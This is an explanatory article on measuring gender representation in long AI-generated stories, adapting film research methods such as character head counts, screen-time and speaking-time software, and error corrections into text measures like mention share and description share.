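# Measuring gender in long AI-written stories with film's screen-time and speaking-time counts

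## Film content analysis and model-written fiction: the basics

Film researchers have counted the women and men in popular films for more than two decades, and for about the last ten years software has let them time how long each gender is visible and how long each is heard. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now write fiction up to the length of a novel, and generating another novel costs only a dollar or two. Some of the film method can be used to audit these stories almost unchanged, especially the practice of writing down the rules before anyone counts. Other parts need substitutes because a generated novel is only text, without the faces, voices, cast list and running time that a film provides.

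People measure gender in films because they think the totals matter to audiences. They argue that one story with few women in it may do little, but that the same imbalance across hundreds of stories shapes what viewers, especially children, expect of women and men. The Geena Davis Institute, a research organisation founded by the actor, has the slogan "if she can see it, she can be it", and in its report *The Reel Truth* (2015) Davis links female leaders on screen to girls' career ambitions. A later report (Geena Davis Institute, 2024) gives a more practical reason, which is that measuring a problem brings it to light and helps to change it. The evidence that these imbalances shape viewers' expectations is thinner than the slogan suggests. *Measuring Gender Representation in Animated Films* (Bamman, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) cites theories from several fields, including cultivation theory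 (years of television pull viewers' picture of the world towards television's) and Albert Bandura's account of how people learn by watching others. However, it takes the effect on children as a premise and measures only films, not viewers. The same is true of the other counts described below. A content analysis can establish that women have a third of the speaking parts, but experiments and long-term audience studies are needed to find out whether that affects children. It seems fair to treat the claim as plausible and the size of the effect as open. Counting has a more modest use regardless, which is to show a studio or a model's developer what they are putting out.

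### Counting under written rules

Content analysis is the systematic counting of defined features in media by trained people or software following written rules. The researcher first chooses a unit of analysis, such as a film, a scene or a character, which is what each row of the data describes. The coding rules then define what counts as a unit and which labels it can get. *It's a Man's (Celluloid) World* (Lauzen, 2026) is a yearly study of the 100 top-grossing films in the United States. It defines a speaking character as anyone seen speaking at least one line. A major character appears in more than one scene and is instrumental to the story. A protagonist is a character from whose perspective the film tells the story. In the films of 2025, women and girls made up 38% of speaking characters and 36% of major characters, and 29% of the films had a sole female protagonist.

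Other counting rules give different figures for the same year. TheWrap's *Only One-Third of Speaking Roles in 2025's Top Films Were Women* reports a figure of 33.6% from the Annenberg Inclusion Initiative, a research group at the University of Southern California. This is lower than Lauzen's figure for speaking roles, but the Initiative's count for leading roles is higher than hers. Its *Hollywood moves from leading to falling behind on gender equality* reports a girl or woman in a lead or co-lead role in 39 of the 100 films, ten more than Lauzen's figure would suggest. Part of the difference arises because Lauzen classes 18% of films as ensembles, where a female co-lead does not count as a sole protagonist.

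The gap in speaking roles is harder to explain. Annenberg's researchers found 4,401 speaking or named characters in the top films of 2024, according to the WIA Report's *Gender Diversity On-Screen and Behind-the-Scenes of the Top 100 Films of 2024* (2025), while Lauzen's total for 2025 is a little over 1,900. In Lauzen's data, women make up a slightly smaller share of major characters than of all speaking characters, which does not support the guess that Annenberg's extra characters are bit parts that go mostly to men. The two teams also take their film lists from different box-office sources. Whatever the cause, a definition can shift the result by four or five percentage points, so an audit of generated novels that does not print its definitions will be hard to compare with other studies.

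Coders also need to apply the rules consistently. *Asymmetrical Academy Awards 2* (Smith, Choueiti and Gall, 2023) covers 30 films nominated for best picture. Several research assistants coded each film independently, then discussed their disagreements. The researchers separately checked agreement on which characters exist and what traits they have. For 21 of the films, they calculated the share of characters that all coders, or all but one, had listed. In four films, that share was below 70%. Gender caused less disagreement, and all the reliability scores below the usual 0.70 threshold were for age or ethnicity. Careful viewers may therefore disagree more about whether a man who shouts one word in a crowd counts as a character than about his gender.

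A count can miss characters and still give roughly accurate percentages. USC Annenberg (2023) reports that its leadership team watched 300 films a fourth time, after three coders had coded each one, because the character totals looked low. The extra viewing added a significant number of characters but barely changed the percentages for gender and other characteristics. This is mildly encouraging for prose, where software will also overlook minor characters, but only if the overlooked characters resemble the rest.

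Two coders can also agree by luck. If a cast is mostly male, two people who write "male" without looking up will match most of the time. Cohen's kappa, the usual correction, compares the observed agreement p_o with the agreement p_e that chance alone would produce, given how often each coder uses each label:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose two coders label 100 characters and each marks 40 as female. They agree on 35 women and 55 men, so p_o is 0.90. Expected chance agreement is 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.52, so kappa is 0.38 / 0.48, or about 0.79. If each coder instead marks only five characters as female, with no overlap, they still agree on 90 characters, all of them labelled male. p_o is still 0.90, but chance agreement rises to 0.905 and kappa falls to about −0.05.

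Published values are usually better than that. Bamman and colleagues had two annotators sort 224 animated characters into humans, animals and others, and the two agreed on 94%, for a kappa of 0.90. In *How LLMs Build Fictional Worlds*, Rohrbacher, Nieth and colleagues (2026) had two people give each of 600 sentences from model-written stories one of five labels for the kind of setting it describes. They agreed on 79.2%, for a kappa of 0.736. Annotators agree less on interpretive labels like these, and labeling gender in prose will sometimes require interpretation too.

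### Characters, time seen, time heard

Lauzen's percentages count each character once, so a waitress with one line counts as much as the heroine. Measuring how long women and men are visible (screen time) or heard speaking (speaking time) corrects for this. The Geena Davis Institute measured both with software that detects faces and voices. In the top non-animated films of 2015, men were on screen 28.5% of the time and women 16.0%. In the films with a female lead, the figures were 24.0% for men and 22.6% for women. Someone counting only leads would classify those films as women's stories, although men were on screen slightly longer.

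Women's share of screen time can also differ from their share of speaking time. In the 2014 films with male leads, women had 12.3% of the screen time and 8.8% of the speaking time, while men had 32.8% and 36.7%. Women were on screen more than a third as long as men but spoke less than a quarter as long.

Prose has no running time, so words replace minutes as the unit of measurement. Text share, the proportion of a story's text about characters that concerns one gender, replaces screen time. Speech share, the proportion of quoted dialogue that one gender speaks, replaces speaking time. A head count of characters works the same way in prose as in film.

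### How a language model writes a long story

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. The user supplies a prompt, which may be as short as "write a story". From the prompt, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities, a step called sampling. The software adds that token to the text, and the model uses the longer text to compute the probabilities for the next one. Because each pick changes what follows, the same prompt can lead to a different story on every run.

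A setting called temperature controls how random the draws are. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. For example, a model might give "he" a probability of 0.6, "she" 0.3 and "it" 0.1 after "The captain turned, and". A temperature of 1 leaves these probabilities unchanged. A temperature of 0.5 changes them to roughly 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, so "he" goes from twice as likely as "she" to four times as likely. At a temperature of 2, "he" is only about 1.4 times as likely. Because the same model can produce different gender shares at different temperatures, a share measured from generated stories is hard to interpret unless the auditor reports the temperature. Early draws also matter far more than later ones. Once the captain is "he", nearly every later pronoun for the captain will match, so a single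 draw in the first paragraph may settle the gender of a character who appears throughout forty chapters.

Stories that a language model generates separately can still be very similar. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) gave four models five near-identical requests for a story, 1,000 times each. Of the resulting 20,000 stories, which average about 640 words, 88.3% contain at least one of the same 11 words. Half feature a lighthouse, and more than a quarter include the name Elias. In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, D K and Hatzel (2026) compared ten models with human writers on the same prompts. The models' stories resembled one another more than the human stories did, and changing the temperature did not meaningfully reduce the similarity. If the harm to audiences lies in repetition, a model that gives millions of readers the same few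 characters is a more plausible cause than any single novelist. This repetition also means that one frequently repeated name can move a gender share by several points.

Asking a model for a long story does not reliably produce one. He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *On Stable Long-Form Generation*, ran each of their instructions five times on models that are now mostly old, and found that the outputs were far too short and varied erratically in length. GPT-4o mini wrote seven sections on average when asked for 100. Newer models do better but are still unreliable. Wan and Chen (2026), in *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking*, asked models for 10,000 words in one go. GPT-5.6 Luna came within a fifth of that target on 74% of first attempts, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash on only 21%.

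The simplest way to get a long story from a model is to ask for one chapter at a time. Rohrbacher and colleagues gave each model a genre and the opening sentence of a published book, asked for a first chapter, and then asked three times for a continuation that took the earlier chapters into account. The stories averaged between 6,500 and 9,400 words, depending on the model. The borrowed openings complicate a gender audit. One, from a 1914 novel, has Lilian Boyd entering a shabby room, so the novelist rather than the model chose to begin that story with a woman.

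The system that Wan and Chen published in September 2026 goes much further, and they tested it at targets from 10,000 to 100,000 words. It works in stages:

1. The model drafts a premise and an outline with a description and a word target for every chapter, 40 chapters for the longest stories. The outline then stays fixed.
2. For each chapter the model receives the original prompt, the outline and a running record, but none of the earlier prose, which it can search or reread if it needs to.
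3. The software rejects a chapter that misses its length target, and the model writes it again.
4. The model updates the record, which holds the current state of each character, past events that may matter later, and promises that the plot has yet to keep.

At the longest setting, the stories averaged about 108,000 words with one model and 95,000 with the other, and they cost $1.32 each with the cheaper DeepSeek model. Another model scored the writing, and its quality scores held steady as the stories got longer. Consistency also held up, though the judging model still found around seven contradictions per 10,000 words.

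The final record of a 100,000-word story lists only about a dozen characters, so the gender of one or two of them can greatly change the book's overall gender balance. The record describes a character's location, goals, relationships, knowledge, possessions and condition, but has no separate entry for gender. The outline and the pronouns in these descriptions will usually keep a character's gender consistent, but the format doesn't guarantee this.

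### From words to characters

Film viewers can recognize a character from scene to scene by face, but software that reads a novel has to identify characters from the text. The first step is coreference resolution, which determines which names, descriptions and pronouns refer to the same character. In "Captain Reyes shut the hatch before she spoke to the crew", it links "she" to "Captain Reyes". Quotation attribution identifies which character speaks each piece of dialogue. In "'We leave at dawn,' said Reyes, and the cook groaned", it assigns the quoted words to Reyes, not the cook. Errors in coreference resolution carry over into quotation attribution, because a line spoken by "she" can't be counted for a character until "she" has been linked to one.

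Portrayed gender is the gender a text gives a character through pronouns, names, titles and descriptions. For example, "Reyes buttoned her coat" portrays Reyes as female. A written character has no actor whose own gender could confirm or contradict the portrayal. A character's gender is unassigned if the text gives none or uses only neutral pronouns, as in "The robot lowered its arm".

An unassigned character, one who has no gender in the story, differs from one whom the counter cannot classify for lack of evidence. Bamman and colleagues inferred the gender of many film characters from the pronouns on fan-written web pages, and they assigned a label only when the evidence met a statistical threshold. Under their rule, a character with six uses of "she" and none of "he" is unclassified, and a seventh "she" is enough to classify the character as female. More text would resolve such a case,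 but it would not help with a robot that is called "it" throughout the story. A count that drops both characters from the total does not distinguish missing evidence from a choice in the story.

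## How screen time and speaking time are measured in film

The screen and speaking times above for the films of 2014 and 2015 come from the Geena Davis Inclusion Quotient (GD-IQ). The Geena Davis Institute developed this software with Google and engineers at the University of Southern California, and ran it on the 100 highest-grossing non-animated films of each year. GD-IQ labels every face and every stretch of speech it detects as female or male, with no unclassified category, and does not identify which character the face or voice belongs to.

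### From faces to screen time

Face-detection software from Google searches the picture for faces. It joins detections of the same face in neighbouring frames into a face track, which is a box that follows the face while it stays in view. Each detection comes with two numbers, a confidence that the object is a face and a probability that the face is female. GD-IQ then does the following:

1. It keeps only detections that pass a confidence threshold of 0.25.
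2. It averages the gender probabilities of the remaining faces in each track.
3. It labels the track female if the average is above 0.5, and male otherwise.
4. It counts the frames with a confident detection in each track and adds up these counts, once for the female tracks and once for all tracks.

The Institute's appendix defines women's screen time as the ratio of the two totals:

women's screen time = face detections in female tracks / face detections in all tracks

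Averaging over a track smooths out brief errors. Suppose an actress turns her head, and the software gives probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.8 that her face is female in five successive frames. The average is 0.7, so all five frames count as female, whereas a frame-by-frame count would have labelled the third one male. The benefit is apparently small, since the Institute got comparable results when it counted individual faces. Averaging can also add errors, because when a track's average falls on the wrong side of 0.5, the software mislabels every frame in it.

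The ratio counts faces, so it doesn't quite measure time. If a 90-minute film shows one woman alone for an hour and four men together for the remaining half hour, the woman is visible for two-thirds of the film. But she contributes 60 face-minutes and the men contribute 120, so women's screen time under this definition is a third.

### From voices to speaking time

For the audio, a neural network first separates speech from music, sound effects and silence. The software then cuts the speech into segments that should each contain a single speaker. To decide whether to cut at a given point, it compares a statistical model that treats the whole stretch as one voice with a model that treats the parts before and after the point as different voices. The two-voice model always fits at least as well because it has more parameters. The software therefore uses the Bayesian information criterion, which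 penalizes extra parameters, and cuts only if the improvement in fit outweighs the penalty.

Next, the software reduces each short slice of a segment to 13 numbers called mel-frequency cepstral coefficients, which summarise how the sound's energy is spread across low and high frequencies. The engineers chose these over pitch because pitch is hard to extract reliably from noisy film soundtracks. The software also shifts the numbers to average zero in every segment, which removes some of the differences between recordings.

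Two Gaussian mixture models then compete to explain the segment. A Gaussian mixture model describes data as a weighted blend of bell curves, 100 of them in this case. The engineers fitted one model to recordings of women and the other to recordings of men. For a segment with slices x_1 to x_T, each model gives a likelihood

L = ∏_t Σ_k w_k N(x_t; μ_k, Σ_k)

where w_k is the weight of bell curve k, and μ_k and Σ_k are its centre and spread. The segment gets the gender of the model with the higher likelihood. Adding up the lengths of the female segments and of the male segments gives the speaking times.

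The training recordings came from general speech databases, but film actors whisper, shout and talk over music. The Institute gives no error rate for its voice or face classifier on film footage, so the margin of error in its figures is unknown.

### The denominator problem

The 2015 screen-time figures, 16.0% for women and 28.5% for men, add up to 44.5%. The speaking-time figures, 15.4% for women and 28.4% for men, add up to 43.8%. Under the appendix's definition of screen time, the figures for women and men would add up to 100%, because every track is either female or male. The headline percentages must therefore have a different denominator.

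The most likely candidate is the film's running time, much of which has no detectable face or no speech. The Institute does not state this, but other data are consistent with it. In *Computational appraisal of gender representativeness in popular movies*, Mazières, Menezes and Roth (2020) took one frame every two seconds from 3,776 films, and their software found a face in about 53% of the frames.

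Women's share is their percentage divided by the sum of the women's and men's percentages. For screen time this is 16.0 / (16.0 + 28.5), or about 36%, and for speaking time it is 15.4 / (15.4 + 28.4), or about 35%. The table gives the same shares for films grouped by the gender of the lead.

| Films of 2015 | Screen time, women / men | Women's share | Speaking time, women / men | Women's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
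| All | 16.0% / 28.5% | 36% | 15.4% / 28.4% | 35% |
| Male lead | 12.9% / 34.5% | 27% | 9.8% / 33.1% | 23% |
| Male and female co-leads | 16.0% / 24.8% | 39% | 16.7% / 25.5% | 40% |
| Female lead | 22.6% / 24.0% | 48% | 26.0% / 23.9% | 52% |

The 16% figure for women is a percentage of the films' running time. Equality in these films would have meant about 22% for each gender, so women had roughly 72% of an equal amount. A reader who takes the 16% for women's share of screen time will compare it with 50% and conclude that women had less than a third of an equal share. The actual imbalance is large, but much smaller than that. The Institute's charts add to the confusion, because some of them show shares while the text beside them uses percentages of running time.

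The Institute's box-office comparison has a similar problem. It says films with female leads earned 15.8% more on average than films with male leads, but its averages of $89.9 million and $75.7 million mean they earned 18.8% more. The difference is 15.8% only as a percentage of the female-led average.

Even a share depends on how the researcher averages it across films. Suppose women and men are each visible for 10% of one film's running time, while in another film women are visible for 10% and men for 40%. Women's shares are 50% and 20%, which average 35%. Adding up the percentages before dividing gives 20 / 70, or about 29%, because the second film has a larger total and so counts for more. The shares in the table use the second method, since the Institute published only averages for each group. Researchers auditing generated novels must make the same choice if the novels differ in length.

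The figures for female leads come from very few films. Three researchers identified the leads by hand, defining a lead as the major force driving the story. They found a female lead in 11% of the 2014 films and 17% of the 2015 films. In those films, women's share of speaking time fell from 62.5% in 2014 to 52% in 2015, but a few leads who spoke unusually often could explain the drop.

In films with male and female co-leads, women had only 39% of the total screen time, even though the researchers classed characters as co-leads only if they had roughly equal screen time. The supporting casts probably account for much of the gap, but GD-IQ can't confirm this because it never links one face track to another and so can't total any single character's screen time.

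### How often the software is wrong

Mazières and colleagues also used software that guesses gender from faces, but they checked the results. They picked 1,000 frames, each from a different film, in which the software had found exactly one face. It had labelled half of the faces female and half male. Each frame then got about five online reviews from members of their research centre. Face detection was 92% accurate, but the gender label was right only 73.9% of the time. Male labels were right 84.5% of the time, compared with only 65% for female labels.

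Uncorrected counts would therefore overstate women's presence. The researchers adjusted the female face ratio, which is the percentage of detected faces that are female, with this formula:

corrected ratio = (1 − λ) + (λ + λ′ − 1) × raw ratio

Here λ is the proportion of male labels that are correct, and λ′ is the same proportion for female labels. With the overall values of λ = 0.845 and λ′ = 0.65, a raw ratio of 40% becomes about 35%. GD-IQ uses different software, so its errors may differ, but the same correction would reduce its 36% to about 33%.

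The formula works better for large groups of films than for single ones. If the software labelled every face in a film male, the corrected ratio would still be 15.5%, even if the film had no women, and no film could score above 65%. The correction assumes that labels are equally reliable in every film, but a "female" label is much more likely to be wrong in a film about an all-male submarine crew.

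The software also overcounted women more in older films, so the researchers corrected four periods separately. A single correction for all years would have understated the rise in women's presence. After correction, the average female face ratio rose from 27% in 1985–1998 to 44.9% in 2014–2019. If the checked frames were spread evenly across the periods, each correction is based on only about 250 of them, so the size of the rise is less certain than the decimal implies.

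Women were less well represented in frames that showed only one face. In the latest period, they appeared in 40% of these frames, about five points below their share of all faces. A count of all faces would not show this difference.

### Matching faces to a named cast

Bamman, Samberg and colleagues (2024) digitised 2,307 films for *Measuring diversity in Hollywood through the large-scale computational analysis of film*. The set consists of the top 50 films at the US box office for each year from 1980 to 2022 and a group of award nominees. Their software identifies each actor and then looks up the actor's gender, rather than guessing it from the face.

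The early steps resemble GD-IQ's. The software detects faces and joins them into tracks, using the overlap between boxes in successive frames. It then converts the face with the highest detection confidence in each track into a list of numbers, which is meant to be similar for any two pictures of the same person. It also converts photographs of the film's cast from IMDb, an online film database, and assigns each track to the actor with the closest match. The actor's gender comes from Wikidata, a public database edited by volunteers, which has gender categories beyond female and male.

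Bamman, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the evolution of camera distance across a century of film*, reuse this method and give its accuracy at identifying people as an F1 score of 0.852. F1 combines precision P, the proportion of identifications that are right, with recall R, the proportion of appearances that the software finds:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The method still makes mistakes, but many of them don't affect the gender totals. If the software confuses two actresses, their individual screen times will be wrong, but the total for women won't change. The method also requires a cast list with photographs, so it can't correctly match an extra who isn't on the list, even if she is on screen for a long time.

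Women's screen time held steady at about 25% from 1980 to 2010 and then rose to around 40% in 2022, according to the university's announcement, *With the help of AI, UC Berkeley researchers confirm Hollywood is getting more diverse* (2024). Because the method identifies the actors by name, the researchers could also compare leading roles with other roles, and they found that every group except white men was less well represented in leading roles. Bamman sees the software as a complement to human viewing, which he expects to be more accurate where researchers have time to watch the films.

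The software studies agree fairly well about older films but less well about recent ones. Mazières and colleagues' figure of 27% for 1985–1998 is close to the Berkeley figure of 25%. For 2014–2019, Mazières and colleagues found 44.9%, which is well above GD-IQ's 36% for 2015 and also above the Berkeley team's 40% for 2022. The choice of films probably explains some of the difference. Mazières and colleagues included films that at least three people were sharing on a file-sharing network in December 2019, and they acknowledge that this favours the tastes of younger internet users. It also means that an older film was included only if people were still sharing it decades later.

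### Screen time and current head counts

Hand-coded counts of female characters have risen more slowly than women's screen time, or barely at all. In the USC Annenberg Inclusion Initiative's series, women's share of speaking roles has stayed at around a third since 2007, when the series began. According to TheWrap, the share peaked at 34.6% in 2022 and did not change between 2024 and 2025. Women's screen time could still rise if their parts grew longer, and the increase in leading roles suggests that they did. The Initiative found a girl or woman in a lead or co-lead role in 20 of the top 100 films of 2007, 55 of those of 2024 and 39 of those of 2025.

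Lauzen finds a clearer rise in the female share of speaking characters, from 28% in 2002 to 38% in 2025, the highest figure in her series. However, 82% of the 2025 films had more male than female speaking characters, and only 12% had more female than male. Her figure for female leads fell, as Annenberg's did. The share of films with a sole female protagonist dropped from 42% in 2024 to 29% in 2025.

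These large falls in leading roles could partly be chance, because a year has only about 100 films and each contributes one result. If we treat a year's films as a random draw from those that studios might have made, the difference between two years has a standard error of about seven percentage points. Lauzen's drop of 13 points and Annenberg's of 16 are each roughly two standard errors. That is enough to suspect a real decline, but another year of data would be more convincing than either drop alone. Lauzen similarly warns that small fluctuations can change the protagonist figure dramatically, while the percentages for the far more numerous speaking characters are steadier.

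The University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) publishes a third series, which treats film leads, total actors, directors and writers as areas of employment. Its *Hollywood Diversity Report 2025* (2025) shows that women gained ground on men in three of these four areas in 2024. In streaming productions, women's representation fell in almost all categories in 2025, according to MyNewsLA's *UCLA Study Reports Decrease of Diversity in Streamers in 2025* (2026). In cinemas, women directed 10.1% of the top 109 films of 2025, down from 15.4% a year earlier, according to TheWrap's *Women Directed Just Over 10% of 2025's Biggest Films*.

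In Lauzen's data for 2025, women made up 48% of speaking characters in films with at least one female director and 36% in films directed only by men. This difference doesn't establish that female directors write or cast more women, since studios may hire female directors for stories that already have many female parts. But film researchers can examine who was hired to direct alongside the characters.

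### What the film method takes for granted

Screen time and speaking time are both measured in seconds. A film runs at the same speed for every viewer, so software can add up the seconds that women's and men's faces are on screen and compare the totals. Researchers still have to sample that time fairly. Some earlier studies used the first frame of each shot, which gives a two-second shot as much weight as a two-minute one. Mazières and colleagues sampled at regular intervals because shots vary so much in length.

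Screen-time totals also count every second equally, however close the camera is. Bamman and colleagues trained software to classify shots by camera distance in 5,205 films and looked at frames with a single recognised actor. Medium close-ups, which typically show a person from the shoulders up, made up a larger proportion of women's frames than of men's. The gap was about five percentage points, or 20% in relative terms, and lasted throughout the century of film they studied. Women had less screen time, but the camera was closer to them for a larger share of it. The researchers connect this with film theorists' argument that cinema presents women as objects to look at, so it would be a mistake to treat the extra closeness as compensation for less screen time.

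Screen time also depends on a character's face being visible. Mazières and colleagues' reviewers checked 1,000 frames in which the software had found one face, and in 137 of them they found another face that it had missed. A character in a helmet or with her back to the camera adds little or nothing to screen time. The same is true of a dead mother whom the other characters discuss throughout the film, even if the plot depends on her.

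Speaking time requires an audible voice, and GD-IQ's method assumes that the sound of the voice is enough to identify the speaker's gender. A narrator who never appears can have a large share of the speaking time and no screen time. Children are harder to classify because a young boy's voice can be acoustically closer to a woman's than to a man's. A viewer would know from the story that he is a boy, but GD-IQ's sound analysis uses only acoustic features.

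Film researchers also start from a finite list of works that audiences have already ranked. The Berkeley team used the top 50 films of each year, Lauzen uses the top 100, and UCLA's latest theatrical list has 109. *Hollywood Directors 2026* (Rushfield, 2026) covers the top 110 films of this year. Lists this short let researchers examine nearly every film that drew a large audience instead of estimating from a sample. These films are also worth studying because many people saw them. The usual averages weight every film on the list equally, though, so the year's biggest hit counts no more than the film in hundredth place.

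The automated methods use the actor's gender as a proxy for the character's. GD-IQ classifies the actor's face and voice. Bamman and colleagues look up the actor in Wikidata, and they note that this reflects how people perceive the actor's gender, which may differ from the character's. For example, Linda Hunt played a male photographer, Billy Kwan, in *The Year of Living Dangerously* (1982), but the Wikidata method would count her scenes as women's screen time.

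Such roles are rare in live-action film, so the substitution seldom changes a total by much. The substitution also gives a gender to characters who might otherwise have none, because a robot played by a man has a man's voice and often his face. Hand coders judge the character directly, but they too rarely find one who is neither female nor male. In Lauzen's count for 2025, 7.1% of female speaking characters and 9.4% of male ones fell into a category for characters who were neither white nor from any listed ethnic group, which includes aliens and robots. She recorded only one speaking character as nonbinary and one as transgender.

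## Replacing screen time with a share of the text

Prose has no running time, and a page of a novel can cover a minute or a decade. A page can also be about an absent character, such as a missing sister whose family is discussing her. An auditor who wants an equivalent of screen time therefore has to choose a unit other than seconds and decide whether absent characters count.

### Story time and reading time

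One candidate is story time, the time that passes for the characters. Narrative theorists distinguish scenes, in which events take roughly as long as they take to read, from summaries, which can cover months in a sentence. In *Why Literary Time is Measured in Minutes*, Underwood (2018) and two graduate students estimated how much time passed in 16 passages of about 250 words from each of 90 novels spanning almost 300 years. The average time per passage fell from several days in the eighteenth century to about 30 minutes in the twentieth. The pace also varied so much within each book that one or two passages would be a poor guide to the whole.

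Story time can be measured, at least roughly. The three readers' estimates for the same passages correlated at 0.78, where 1 would be a perfect match. *Using GPT-4 to measure the passage of time in fiction* (Underwood, 2023) found that the model's estimates for 121 passages correlated with human ones at 0.68, close to the 0.74 between human readers. Whole books were harder for the models of that period. *Too Long, Didn't Model* (Hamilton, Hicke and colleagues, 2025) tested seven leading models on the plot, setting and elapsed time of novels, and none tracked these consistently once the text grew long enough.

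Newer models may estimate story time better, but even perfect estimates would make poor weights for a gender audit. Suppose 20 pages of a novel each describe one hour in a man's life, and one page summarises ten years of a woman's. Ten years is 87,600 hours, so the woman would get more than 99.9% of the story time, though only one of the 21 pages is about her.

Stories within stories are also hard to time. When the monster in *Frankenstein* tells his tale, the time narrated could be the hour he spends talking or the month he describes. Underwood's team counted the month if the passage lay wholly inside his tale. But if a character mentioned her childhood in a short speech, they counted only the minute or two the speech would take. The estimate therefore depends on the length of the passage, and Underwood warns against scaling such estimates up to a whole book.

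Reading time is a better substitute for screen time. Jasinskaja (2025) cites estimates, pooled from many studies, that adults read English fiction silently at about 260 words a minute on average, and aloud at 183. At the silent rate, a 250-word passage takes just under a minute, and one of Wan and Chen's 108,000-word generated stories takes almost seven hours. Readers skim some passages and linger on others, but a newly generated story has no recorded reading times, so the practical assumption is that every word takes equally long. A share of the words is then also a share of the reading time.

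Many words in a novel are about weather, furniture or history rather than any character. Text share leaves these words out of the denominator, so the shares for women and men add up to 100%, unlike the Geena Davis Institute's screen-time percentages.

### Character-space

In *The One vs. the Many* (2003), the literary critic Alex Woloch argues that characters compete for a novel's limited attention. Woloch calls the place each one ends up with a character-space, which includes the character's position in the story as well as the amount of attention. *Pride and Prejudice*, for example, follows Elizabeth Bennet's thoughts for hundreds of pages but gives her sister Mary a handful of remarks.

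In *The Transformation of Gender in English-Language Fiction*, Underwood, Bamman and Lee (2018) adapted the idea of character-space, loosely by their own account, into a quantity that software can count. Their version measures how much room a character gets in the text, but not the character's position in the story. A servant who carries messages and a villain who drives the plot have the same character-space if each is mentioned 50 times.

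### Four measures

Each measure below adds up a quantity separately for all characters portrayed as female (F) and all characters portrayed as male (M), then divides the female total by the sum of the two totals.

**Mention share** counts every name, description or pronoun that refers to a character:

mention share = mentions_F / (mentions_F + mentions_M)

**Description share** counts the words attached to a character, which are the verbs the character governs, the adjectives that modify the character and the nouns the character possesses:

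description share = describing words_F / (describing words_F + describing words_M)

**Window share** cuts the story into windows of fixed length and counts, for each character, the windows in which that character is present. The simplest test of presence is at least one mention:

window share = windows_F / (windows_F + windows_M)

**Head count** gives every character a weight of one:

head count share = characters_F / (characters_F + characters_M)

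The sentence "Tired, Anna lifted her bag" contains two mentions of Anna ("Anna" and "her") and three describing words ("tired", "lifted" and "bag"). "They wrote to Anna" contains one mention of her and no describing words, because she is not the subject of the verb.

Characters of unassigned gender (U) stay out of all four formulas, and the auditor reports them in a figure of their own:

unassigned share = total_U / (total_F + total_M + total_U)

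Head count is the easiest measure to explain, and the only one of the four that measures the same kind of thing as Lauzen's counts of speaking characters, but it is easily skewed in prose. Underwood and Bamman, in *The Gender Balance of Fiction, 1800-2007*, preferred to count words because a head count forces the researcher to decide how much weight minor characters deserve. BookNLP, the program they used, groups the names in a novel into characters and finds the words attached to each. The version behind their research worked from proper names, so it missed anyone known only as "the footman" and could split a character with an unusual nickname into two. A split adds a person to the head count, but it doesn't change the number of words describing characters of each gender, as long as both halves get the right gender.

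Window share depends heavily on the length of the window. If each window is one word long, every one-word mention fills its own window, so the window share is nearly the same as the mention share. If one window covers the whole story, every character is counted once, and the window share equals the head count share. Any length in between gives a mixture of the two, so a window share means little unless the auditor states the window length.

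The formula for window share adds up characters, just as the screen-time software adds up faces. If one woman appears in all ten windows of a chapter and four men appear together in five of them, the totals are 10 and 20, and the window share is 33%. An auditor who counted windows containing any woman and windows containing any man would get 10 and 5, or a share of 67%. Both measures are reasonable, but readers need the written rules to know which one a percentage refers to. The rules should also cover plurals. "The sisters" could count once, once for each sister, or not at all, and "they" may refer to a woman and a man together.

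### One chapter, four answers

Suppose an auditor cuts a 2,000-word chapter with two characters, Anna and Ben, into ten windows of 200 words. In the first six windows, Ben repairs a boat alone. Anna visits him in the next two. The last two contain village rumours about Anna, after both have gone home.

| Measure | Anna | Ben | Female share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| Describing words | 30 | 70 | 30% |
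| Windows present | 4 | 8 | 33% |
| Head count | 1 | 1 | 50% |

Anna has the higher mention share in this chapter, but Ben's description share is more than twice hers. Sentences about Ben tend to list his actions, such as "Ben scraped the hull, sanded it and mixed the paint", which has three verbs but mentions him only once. Other characters' rumours about Anna include sentences such as "No one had written to Anna or heard from her", which mentions her twice without describing her.

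The window share of 33% counts Anna as present in the two windows of rumours, where a camera would not have shown her. If the auditor counts only windows in which a character is physically in the scene, Anna has two, Ben still has eight, and the share falls to 20%. This stricter rule comes closest to screen time, but it is harder to automate because someone has to judge whether "Anna had always hated the harbour" means she is at the harbour or only in a neighbour's thoughts.

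An auditor who saw all these figures before choosing a measure could report either a female majority or a large male majority from the same 2,000 words. Auditors can avoid this by choosing the measure before counting or by publishing several. For generated fiction, I would publish at least the mention share and the description share, since the gap between them is itself informative.

In real books, the female share also varies with what is counted. *Gender stereotypes and education* compares school textbooks from Malaysia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Bangladesh. Averaged over the four countries, the female share was 35.9% for names, 40.1% for gendered nouns and 18.4% for being named first. In the Pakistani book, it was 13.6% for names and 46.9% for gendered nouns.

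If the chapter also had a harbour pilot, whom the text mentions 20 times without giving a gender, the female share of gendered mentions would still be 60%, and the unassigned share would be 20 / 120, or 17%. If the auditor divided by all 120 mentions instead, the female share would drop to 50%, although men had gained no mentions. Reporting the unassigned share separately also shows how much the pilot could matter. The female share would in effect be 50% if every reader imagined the pilot as a man, and 67% if every reader imagined a woman.

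### When the narrator is "I"

If Ben tells the story himself, "Ben scraped the hull" becomes "I scraped the hull", and the events stay the same. The English word "I" has no gender, so software that relies on names and third-person pronouns counts Ben's 40 mentions, 70 describing words and 8 windows as unassigned instead of male. Anna is then the only character with an assigned gender, and the female share rises to 100% on all four measures. Only the unassigned share shows the problem, rising from zero to 40% of mentions, 70% of describing words and 67% of windows.

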